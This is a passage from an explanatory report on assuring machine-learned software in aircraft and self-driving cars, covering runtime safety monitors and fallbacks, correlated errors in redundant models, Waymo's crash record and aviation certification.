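Engineers can have that initial confidence only in a simple monitor. A geofence monitor needs a position, a velocity, a map of the fence and a few equations, and engineers can trace every line of its code to a requirement. Fenn and colleagues describe how designers complicate a monitor by adding checks for parts of the operating domain where the learned function may perform badly. Each added check makes the monitor harder to verify.

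A monitor with fault-free software can still fail if its boundary or position data is wrong. If the boundary leaves out wind, the monitor will act too late even if it calculates that boundary perfectly. The position data can be wrong or missing because satellite navigation can fail or be jammed. Engineers can use established methods for these problems, such as adding inertial sensors that need no outside signal.

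### What false alarms cost

In the example, the monitor raises ten alarms for every dangerous error, so at least nine of the ten are false. Because of these false alarms, the fallback may fail no more than once in 10 million activations. If the monitor raised alarms only for real dangers, the limit would be once in a million.

Even nine false alarms in 1,000 hours would be a good result. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. To achieve this result, it can give a false alarm on at most one check in 4 million.

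Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by loosening a limit, but the monitor then acts later or misses more problems. Researchers tested this in simulation with their taxiing network, starting the aircraft at different distances and angles from the centreline and counting how many runs stayed within a limit. Almost none stayed within 30 feet, and about half stayed within 40 feet. Every run would stay within a much larger limit, but that limit might also allow the aircraft to leave the runway.

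In flight, false alarms affect safety as well as reliability, because each activation exposes the aircraft to whatever risk the fallback carries. Winther and Fredriksen regard needless activations as a problem of reliability and not of safety, which makes them easier to accept. Their view is right for a factory machine that can stop.

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) use reinforcement learning to find a good rule for when to switch. The rule balances safety against disruption, since a recovery manoeuvre will probably interrupt the flight. For a critical function, engineers would also have to assure the learned rule, unless they could convert it into something simple enough to check.

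An intermediate layer can also reduce how often the fallback acts. Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system brings the plant back within safe bounds without stopping it, and a separate shutdown system acts only if that fails. If such a layer handled nine of every ten alarms in the example, the fallback would take over once in 1,000 hours and could be allowed to fail once in a million activations. The layer would not need strong assurance, because the fallback would still be there when it failed, but its own interventions would have to avoid creating new dangers.

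The designers must also make the learned controller take account of the monitor. Otherwise it may choose safe manoeuvres that a more conservative monitor would classify as dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the controller may have to choose a slightly worse manoeuvre to avoid triggering an intervention.

### Learned software in a fighter

The best-known flights of this kind used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified for testing flight controls. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed computers for machine learning in 2022.

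The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12, from two programmes. One programme's software fought simulated opponents at long range, and the other's practised dogfights against simulated aircraft. Engineers could change the software and fly it again within hours, which an official attributed to the safety trips.

The dogfighting programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. The learned software eventually flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in 1.1 seconds.

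Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot on these flights. He told The Air Current that a safety trip could be "disconcerting", because the situation still seems to get worse before it slowly improves. He also said every test was officially low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16, even though the learned software was "completely unproven".

Twenty-one flights are too few to show much about the arrangement's reliability. By the zero-failure formula, completing them all without a loss would rule out only loss rates above about 14 percent per flight. The case for safety rested on the older system of limits and on the pilot, who was the final fallback. A cargo aircraft with nobody on board would not have that fallback.

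In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their blended guard on the same aircraft, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test points, the guard kept the aircraft above an altitude floor, below a ceiling and on the right side of a geofence. The measured load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*, because the control system responded in a more complicated way than the equations assumed. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth. The guard also began to act well above the altitude floor, so it restricted some safe flying.

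These flights didn't test the guard on learned software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier tested a related guard in simulation, on a neural network that flew a detailed model of the X-62A.

More flights with learned software followed in April 2026. Kohler describes two programmes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In one, learned software used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. The company doesn't give the number of attempts or say how often a safety trip interrupted one. The other programme tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators, but Kohler gives no figures for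 how well they worked.

### Guards that need learned perception

A simple monitor can check the X-62A's limits because conventional instruments can measure load, altitude and speed. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system **assuredly guarded** if its guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive the world or to choose an action. They call it **unassuredly guarded** if the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception.

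A guard needs a local model, which records what is around the aircraft now, and a domain model, which describes how those things move. Engineers can usually write the domain model from physics. For a geofence, conventional navigation provides the local model. For a vehicle on a runway, the local model may have to come from a learned camera system, and the guard will then be affected by that system's mistakes.

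The table shows how this affects some of the designs that Bloomfield and Rushby compare.

| Guard | Where its local model comes from | Can engineers assure the system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional backup | Conventional sensors and software | Yes, for the dangers it covers | May act too often or too crudely |
| Check on planned actions | The learned perception it shares with the controller | No | Misses whatever the perception misses |
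| Both together | Both sources | Yes, through the backup | More parts to coordinate |

In the combined design, the check on planned actions works like the limitation system in a nuclear power station. It can't support a strong claim by itself, but it should reduce how often the backup has to act. Giving the guard a separate learned perception system would help only to the extent that the two systems fail independently.

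A guard can sometimes use a much simpler local model than the controller. In the Uber crash, for example, it might have been enough to detect that something was in the way, without classifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that this simpler perception would be more trustworthy, but they say it is hard to provide credible assurance of that. Simpler perception may also cause more false alarms. In their example, a car's controller correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard.

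### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Without an independent measurement, engineers can try to detect when the learned model is likely to be wrong. They can compare each picture with the training data to flag unfamiliar inputs, or estimate how uncertain the model is about its answer. A poor score on either check would trigger the fallback.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that builds guarded AI systems, explains why a model's confidence is a weak basis for a safety decision. Uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, just when a monitor most needs them. A model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen, and its estimate of its own errors has the same blind spots as its answers. The paper accepts confidence as useful evidence but not as a replacement for an independent check.

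The false alarm rates are also far too high. Researchers often compare detectors that are set to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs. At that setting, a detector gives a false alarm on one familiar picture in 20, or 1,800 times an hour at ten pictures a second. The earlier example allowed nine false alarms in 1,000 hours. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but many would last for seconds because successive pictures are so similar. Engineers could set the detector to accept more familiar pictures, but it would then miss more unfamiliar ones.

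The limit on misses is just as strict. A detector that caught 99 percent of dangerous errors would still miss 10,000 times as many as the example allows. In experiments on emergency landing by drones, existing monitors were too unreliable to ensure safety, which gives little reason to expect a much better detection rate soon.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors, because a model can also be wrong about familiar inputs. For example, if annotators had labelled a certain kind of closed runway as open, the model could make the same mistake and the detector would raise no alarm. The detector would also raise false alarms when the model handled an unfamiliar image correctly.

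Such detectors may still be useful as an extra layer above an assured backup, where they only need to reduce how often the backup intervenes. A detector that catches 90 percent of errors early would do that well, provided its false alarms triggered only a mild response, such as a slower approach.

### When there is no safe fallback

A monitor helps only if it has something safe to switch to. Fenn and colleagues note that designs where the monitor simply disconnects a faulty function are based on the assumption that losing the function is less serious than a wrong output from it. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a nuclear reactor can shut down. An aircraft in cruise can usually hold its height and heading while the crew or a ground operator decides what to do.

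There are fewer fallback options close to the ground. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a 3-degree path descends about 3.8 metres per second, so from a height of 15 metres it reaches the runway in 4 seconds. The natural fallback is to climb away, but jet engines can take several seconds to reach full thrust from a low setting, and the aircraft may touch the ground first. Touching down is usually harmless on a clear runway, but the aircraft may not be over one if the monitor has just found that the learned system misjudged the runway's position.

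During take-off, an aircraft can brake safely at low speed, but above a certain speed it no longer has room to stop and must continue into the air. A fallback that always brakes would then be dangerous. An aircraft with no working engines or very little fuel may be unable to abandon a bad approach and try again. A learned system that chooses an emergency landing site therefore works in the conditions where a fallback is hardest to provide.

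Engineers can apply the geofence calculation to each phase of flight. They simulate the fallback from every state the aircraft might be in and find where the aircraft's path stops being safe. If no state in a phase has a positive margin, the monitor can't protect the aircraft during that phase, and the learned controller has full authority in practice.

### Changing the operation so that a simple guard is enough

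Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the conditions in which a system operates. An autonomous shuttle on an isolated track, for example, doesn't need sophisticated perception. Winther and Fredriksen suggest something similar for cars on ordinary roads. A cable in the road could emit a signal marking the lane, which a few lines of conventional code could follow. Radar or lidar with simple rules could prevent collisions. Learned software could then handle tasks such as smoother cruise control, where an error would be annoying but not dangerous.

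The equivalent for aircraft would be to put more of the sensors on the ground. An airport could fit every vehicle with a transponder and allow aircraft to land only after a conventional system confirmed that the runway was clear. A monitor could then detect vehicles without interpreting images. It would not detect animals or debris, so the airport would also need fences and ground radar.

Another option is to restrict when the learned controller may act. It could fly the approach down to a height from which a conventional fallback can always climb away safely, and a conventional landing system could fly the rest. The guard would use a radio altimeter, which measures height with reflected radio waves, to detect when the aircraft reached that height.

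Bloomfield and Rushby extend this idea with "micro-ODDs", narrow sets of conditions that each have their own simple guard. A car might use radar and emergency braking in slow traffic, while on a motorway it might use cameras that look further ahead and slow down early. Each guard would be easier to assure than one covering all conditions, and should cause fewer false alarms. The system would also need an assured way to recognise which conditions it was in. For aircraft, height, speed and whether the wheels are on the ground would often be enough, and conventional sensors already measure all three.

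These changes cost money and limit where the aircraft can fly. A learned landing function that needs an airport with transponders, ground radar and a conventional landing system would be useless at small airfields without them, where landing by camera alone would be most valuable.

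## Several different models in place of one

At an airfield without transponders or ground radar, engineers could still check a learned model against other learned models. Suppose an aircraft has two systems, or channels, that each locate the runway, and each fails on one approach in 10^4. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same approach with a probability of:

10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8

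When two channels disagree, there is no way to tell which is right, so the aircraft still needs a fallback. Three channels can vote, and the vote fails only when at least two of them fail. The probability of that is about 3 × 10^-8. It would fall to 10^-9 if each channel failed once in about 55,000 approaches, a rate that engineers could demonstrate by testing. The three channels together could then hold full authority in the strict sense, although none of them would come close to the standard alone.

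Aircraft designers already use this reasoning for hardware, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, cautions that the reasoning does not apply directly to software design faults.

### When the channels share failures

Suppose that 1 percent of one channel's failures also defeat the other, perhaps because the same glare blinds both cameras. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the pair fails with a probability of about:

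0.01 × *p* + *p*^2

| Failure probability of each channel | Pair, if independent | Pair, if 1% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10^-8 | 10^-6 |
| 5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 10^-5 | 10^-10 | 10^-7 |
| 10^-7 | 10^-14 | 10^-9 |

Halving each channel's failure rate only halves the pair's failure rate, and even that assumes shared failures also fall by half. If engineers fix only the failures that affect a single channel, the pair's failure rate stays at about 10^-6 no matter how many they fix.

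### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed too much. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

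Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

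In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

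Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these. Some programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose the multi-version method, and several former students objected that the experiment used a small problem, casual development methods and too little testing. They said their own experiments, with stricter methods, had produced few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics should not have counted only identical faults, because a vote fails when most programs fail on the same input, even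 if their faults are different. They also pointed out that the NASA-led study, which used methods close to the critics' own, had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's figures show that voting did help. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a vote among three failed 0.4 times in 10,000, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold, based on their individual failure counts. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for failure rates like 10^-9, but they never concluded that it was useless.

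In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. It mostly removed the effect of a few bad programs, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Many of the remaining failures occurred because several AI systems had written programs that calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, and voting cannot correct a mistake shared by most of the programs voting.

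### How learned models come to share errors

Learned perception models can share errors for several reasons. Two teams may train on the same public images or follow the same mistaken labelling rule. Networks with similar designs tend to learn similar features. Some scenes, such as a runway hidden by fog, are hard for any model.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured shared errors in a driving simulator. It compared one detector run on images from several cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the first, with several different detectors run on images from one camera. The table gives the share of objects, including false detections, that every version got wrong. The last column shows the share expected if the versions erred independently and were all as accurate as the first.

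| Versions | One model, several cameras | Several models, one camera | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% | 0.03% |

Using different models helped more than using different viewpoints, but five models still shared about 160 times as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent. Pairs of models with similar designs generally shared more errors than pairs with different designs, though the pair that shared the most came from two different families.

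These figures also assume a perfect rule for combining the answers, which picks the right answer whenever any version has it. Real voting did much worse. On a standard accuracy score, the best single model reached 0.588. Keeping only the detections that at least half of the models agreed on raised the score to 0.609 with four models but lowered it to 0.559 with five. Adding models also increased disagreement. All five were right about only 63 percent of objects, so a system that raised an alarm at every disagreement would do so very often.

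### Larger studies of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on a larger scale, comparing more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures, which is a bad sign for combining very accurate models. The figures don't transfer directly to cameras, but they show how similar the errors of different developers' models can be.

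*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects correlation to joint failure:

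joint failure = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The researchers had pairs of models judge the same false claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly.

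Correlation matters far more when errors are rare. If each channel fails once in 10^4 approaches and *ρ* is 0.26, the first term is 10^-8 and the second is 2.6 × 10^-5. The pair would fail once in about 38,000 approaches, which is less than four times better than one channel. If each channel failed once in 10^5 approaches, the pair could reach a failure rate of 10^-9 only with a correlation below about 0.0001.

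Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay at 0.26 as errors became rarer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it might rise, because failures in AI-written programs coincided more on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Overall, voting achieved only about 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

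Even exact pairwise correlations don't determine how often a larger group fails. Suppose there are three models and four equally common kinds of scene. In the first design, all three models fail on one kind of scene, and a different single model fails on each of the others. In the second, no model fails on one kind of scene, and a different pair fails on each of the others. Both designs have the same error rates and zero correlation between any two models' errors. But a majority vote is wrong in a quarter of scenes in the first design and three-quarters in the second.

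*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that the 67 models in the study were all wrong on 5.2 percent of mathematics questions, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2 percent represents only 17 questions, so the exact rate is uncertain.

### Different data, different sensors or a conventional channel

Engineers can make two channels differ in several ways, each of which leaves some errors in common.

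| What differs | Errors this can separate | Errors the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps and labelling mistakes in one dataset | Scenes missing from both datasets, fog, a dirty camera |
| Sensors | Glare, darkness or dirt that affects one sensor | Scenes missing from both datasets, mistakes in combining the results |
| One learned channel, one conventional | Mistakes the model learned from its data | A false sensor reading, a wrong requirement |

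Different training data is the weakest of these on its own, because two teams that collect pictures separately will probably both miss an event that occurs once in a million approaches. Different sensors give more reason to expect separate failures, because a low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

But the aircraft has to act on a single picture of its surroundings, so something must combine the models' results. The software that did this in Uber's self-driving car failed in the 2018 crash. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design in which the system uses its current picture of the world to predict what each sensor will report next, and a large prediction error prompts closer analysis. If a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, for example, the system could infer that something is hiding it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this design to justify only modest confidence.

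Pairing a learned channel with a conventional one has a particular advantage if the conventional channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. The pair can then fail only if that channel has a fault, so the probability is at most:

10^-4 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-6

Suppose the learned channel fails once in 10^4 approaches, and engineers are 95 percent confident that the conventional channel has no faults. Multiplying 10^-4 by the 5 percent chance of a fault gives a probability of at most 5 × 10^-6 per approach that both channels fail. The multiplication is valid even if both channels fail on the same approaches, because whether the conventional program contains a fault doesn't change from one approach to the next. To reach 10^-9, engineers would still need to test the conventional channel, and they may have no conventional channel that can detect a vehicle on a runway.

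### A pedestrian under the car

In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the victim under a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response to the accident probably contributed to that decision.

They use the accident to question whether diverse perception systems would fail independently. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Training data might include other objects in that position, such as traffic cones, but every system would have to generalise from a cone to a person. Several companies' systems could all fail at that, even if they shared no data or code. Different sensors might not help either, if they all point outwards and can no longer detect a person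 beneath the car. A pressure sensor under the chassis might work better, but the designers would have fitted one only if they had thought of the danger.

Nobody has shown that other systems would have misread this scene, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it. Bloomfield and Rushby's broader worry is that, however many strange situations engineers deal with, there always seem to be more. Each is very rare, but any of them might cause every channel to fail.

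### Why tests can't establish independence

Suppose two channels each fail once in 10^4 approaches. To show that they fail independently, engineers would have to show that the second also fails in no more than one in 10,000 of the approaches where the first fails. For 95 percent confidence, they would need to observe about 30,000 failures of the first channel with no joint failure. That would take about 3 × 10^8 approaches, as many as it takes to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-8 for the pair directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify independence at such low rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it.

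Weaker claims are easier to test. To show that the channels share no more than 1 percent of their failures, engineers need to observe about 300 failures of the first channel with no joint failures, which would take about 3 million approaches. That result would support a joint failure rate of 10^-6 per approach. Even one joint failure early in the test would be a useful warning.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they find it hard to show how much any particular system gains. In the design they rate highest, diverse perception systems build one shared picture of the world, with an assured conventional backup behind them. The diverse systems then only have to make the backup's interventions rare enough to tolerate. Even if two models' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the second model would help, because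 it would be right in about 70 percent of the cases where the first was wrong.

In the last seconds of a camera-guided landing, there may be no backup that can act in time. The diverse models would then have to meet the 10^-9 limit by themselves, but removing 70 percent of the errors would make them only about three times as reliable as one model.

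## What learned systems are trusted with in cars and aircraft today

Driverless taxis already use learned perception to carry passengers through busy streets. Their designers have an easier problem than the designers of an aircraft landing system, because a taxi can usually stop when something goes wrong. But the taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and no learned system in an aircraft has a comparable record.

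### The taxis' crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the largest published record. By June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes human crash rates from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It has published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

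Aviation limits are per hour, so comparing them with these figures requires an average speed. The table assumes 15 miles per hour, which is plausible for city taxis and makes the total about 18 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, every rate would be two-thirds higher. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, per hour | Human drivers, per hour |
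|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 3.2 × 10^-6 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 4.4 × 10^-6 | 2.4 × 10^-5 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 5.7 × 10^-5 |

The rate of serious crashes is close to 10^-7 per hour, the aviation limit for a hazardous failure, which may seriously injure or kill a few people. The comparison is loose because the aviation limit applies to a single failure condition, while the taxi rate covers crashes from every cause, including those caused by other drivers. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. With 95 percent confidence, it could be as high as 4.3 × 10^-7 per hour. The count may be slightly low, since Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this class if it cannot get the police report in time.

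The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't reliably compare its taxis with them alone. Beating human drivers is a much easier standard than the one for avionics, because the average driver has a serious crash about 3,000 times as often as the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure allows.

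The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's crash record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the US government, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. At 15 miles per hour, Waymo's rate is about 2 × 10^-5 such crashes per hour.

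The two analyses agree closely on injuries, with IIHS finding 81 percent fewer injury crashes and Waymo 82 percent. IIHS found that Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, such as Cruise, which had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data, because they do not publish how far their cars drive without a human.

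### What the miles show about deaths

Human drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the result holds only if none of its crashes was fatal.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so up to three of its crashes in that class could have been fatal. The upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes depends heavily on the exact number:

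| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The mileage alone is therefore not enough to show that the taxis kill less often than the average driver. The large drop in serious injuries makes it likely that they do, since whatever prevents serious crashes should prevent many fatal ones. The national rate of 1.1 is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, which is why Waymo advises against using national averages.

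The taxis' driving record is much further from supporting a claim of aviation-level safety. Even if it included no fatal crashes, it would show only that they happen less than about 1.7 × 10^-7 times per hour. Showing a rate below 10^-9 per hour would require 45 billion miles without a fatal crash. The taxis drove roughly 220 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026, so reaching that total at the same pace would take about 300 years.

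### What stands behind the record

The crash rates measure the whole service, and the learned software is only one part of it. Waymo's safety reports describe duplicate braking and steering, a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails, and a separate collision-avoidance system that covers the road just ahead and behind. Remote staff can also advise the car in a confusing situation, for instance on how to get around a blocked lane, but they do not steer it.

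The crash totals don't show how often these safeguards intervened, so the learned software could be making dangerous errors much more often than the crash rate suggests. The record is therefore weak evidence of how safe a learned model would be with full authority in the strict sense.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of Waymo's software, because the company kept changing it, assessing each new release before putting it on the road. Only part of the total is therefore direct evidence about the current version. Combining versions is reasonable for a taxi company, because passengers care about the safety of the service as it develops.

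IIHS classifies Waymo's taxis as Level 4 on the scale of car automation from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, for example, so the record doesn't show how well the taxis drive in it. No car has reached Level 5, which would mean driving itself anywhere in any conditions.

### Learned software in civil aircraft

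Civil aviation has started with much less critical jobs. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small neural network that recommends the best cruising altitude. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs far more computing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company chose this function because its risk is low. The function is classed as DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

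Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The two sides then agreed in writing on what evidence would show that the network complies with existing rules. This agreement covers the method of approval but does not approve a finished product. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on an industry panel where a Collins engineer explained the choice of function. He said that the network offered pilots nothing new and that the company wanted to test the certification path itself. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

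Other companies expected quicker approvals. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped to have PilotEye certified by early 2025. PilotEye, which uses a neural network to detect objects in camera images and show them to the crew, would have been the first cockpit equipment with machine learning to win approval. Later in 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected Europe's first approvals of learned software by the end of that year.

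Researchers have gone one step further than Collins, to Level C, with a system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways (cited by Christensen and colleagues). The system was a research demonstration, not an approved product. Its developers first met the requirements for Level D, then used two neural networks of different designs for Level C, so that one could make up for the other's mistakes.

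Level C makes this use of two networks much easier to defend. If each network failed once in 10,000 hours, the two could share almost a tenth of their failures and still meet the limit of 10^-5 per hour for a major failure. The same pair would miss the limit for a catastrophic failure even if their failures were fully independent.

Landing is more demanding, and there the work is still experimental. The FAA and Daedalean spent a year studying a system that guides small aircraft to a runway by camera, as Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe. It works in four steps:

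1. A neural network finds runways in the camera image, and conventional software tracks them.
2. A second network measures the shape of the chosen runway in a small part of the image.
3. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from that shape and smooths the results over time.
4. A detector checks whether each image resembles those the networks can handle.

The system is limited to hard runways in daylight and good visibility. Its developers initially intended it as optional equipment to help a pilot land if satellite navigation failed, although they also analysed its use without a pilot. The flight tests, which FAA researchers attended, consisted of eighteen approaches on two flights in Florida in March 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the cases where it failed. Even eighteen perfect approaches would have ruled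 out only failure rates above about 15 percent, so the flights tested the system's design and development process more than its reliability.

Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses learned software for three functions in its automation: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the panel that conventional methods do everything else. In one demonstration, an aircraft taxiing by itself stopped for an unexpected object without pilot action. Durand said that hardware and software around each learned module must detect the module's faults, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. Learned software has had wider control in the X-62A fighter, but a conventional safety system and a pilot could take over.

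### Why one test can cover a whole network

The DO-178C process depends partly on structural coverage, which fails for a neural network because the code that runs one has so few branches. For a simple network, the code is a short loop that, for each neuron, multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The only branch is the check for a negative total.

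Suppose engineers run one picture through a network of 300 neurons. The computer executes every line of the loop 300 times, once for each neuron. Some totals will be negative and others positive, so the branch goes both ways. This single test achieves 100 percent coverage, even by the strict criterion for Level A. The engineers would get the same coverage if they replaced all the weights with random numbers, even though the weights determine how the network behaves.

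A stricter measure could count combinations of active and inactive neurons, but there are far too many of these to cover.

In conventional software, low test coverage can expose code that no requirement calls for. According to slides from Collins Aerospace (2023), coverage of a neural network can't reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the requirements or data. Tracing code to requirements doesn't help either, because the code is the same loop whether the network finds runways or recommends altitudes.

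DO-178C still applies to the software that runs a network on the aircraft. It can help show that the onboard computer carries out the network's calculation correctly, but engineers need other evidence that the calculation itself is right.

### What EASA asks for

EASA begins with the division of work between people and software. EASA distinguishes four levels:

| EASA level | What the AI does | What people do |
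|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Do not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Make the decisions |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or acts automatically | Oversee it |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Have a limited role in real time, or none |

These levels are separate from the DAL, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. Collins's altitude function is at Level 1 because a pilot decides, and at DAL D because bad advice does little harm.

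Level 2 depends on people noticing errors in time, and experience with cars gives some reason to doubt that they will. IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. EASA also warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. It therefore asks applicants to show that the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal situations.

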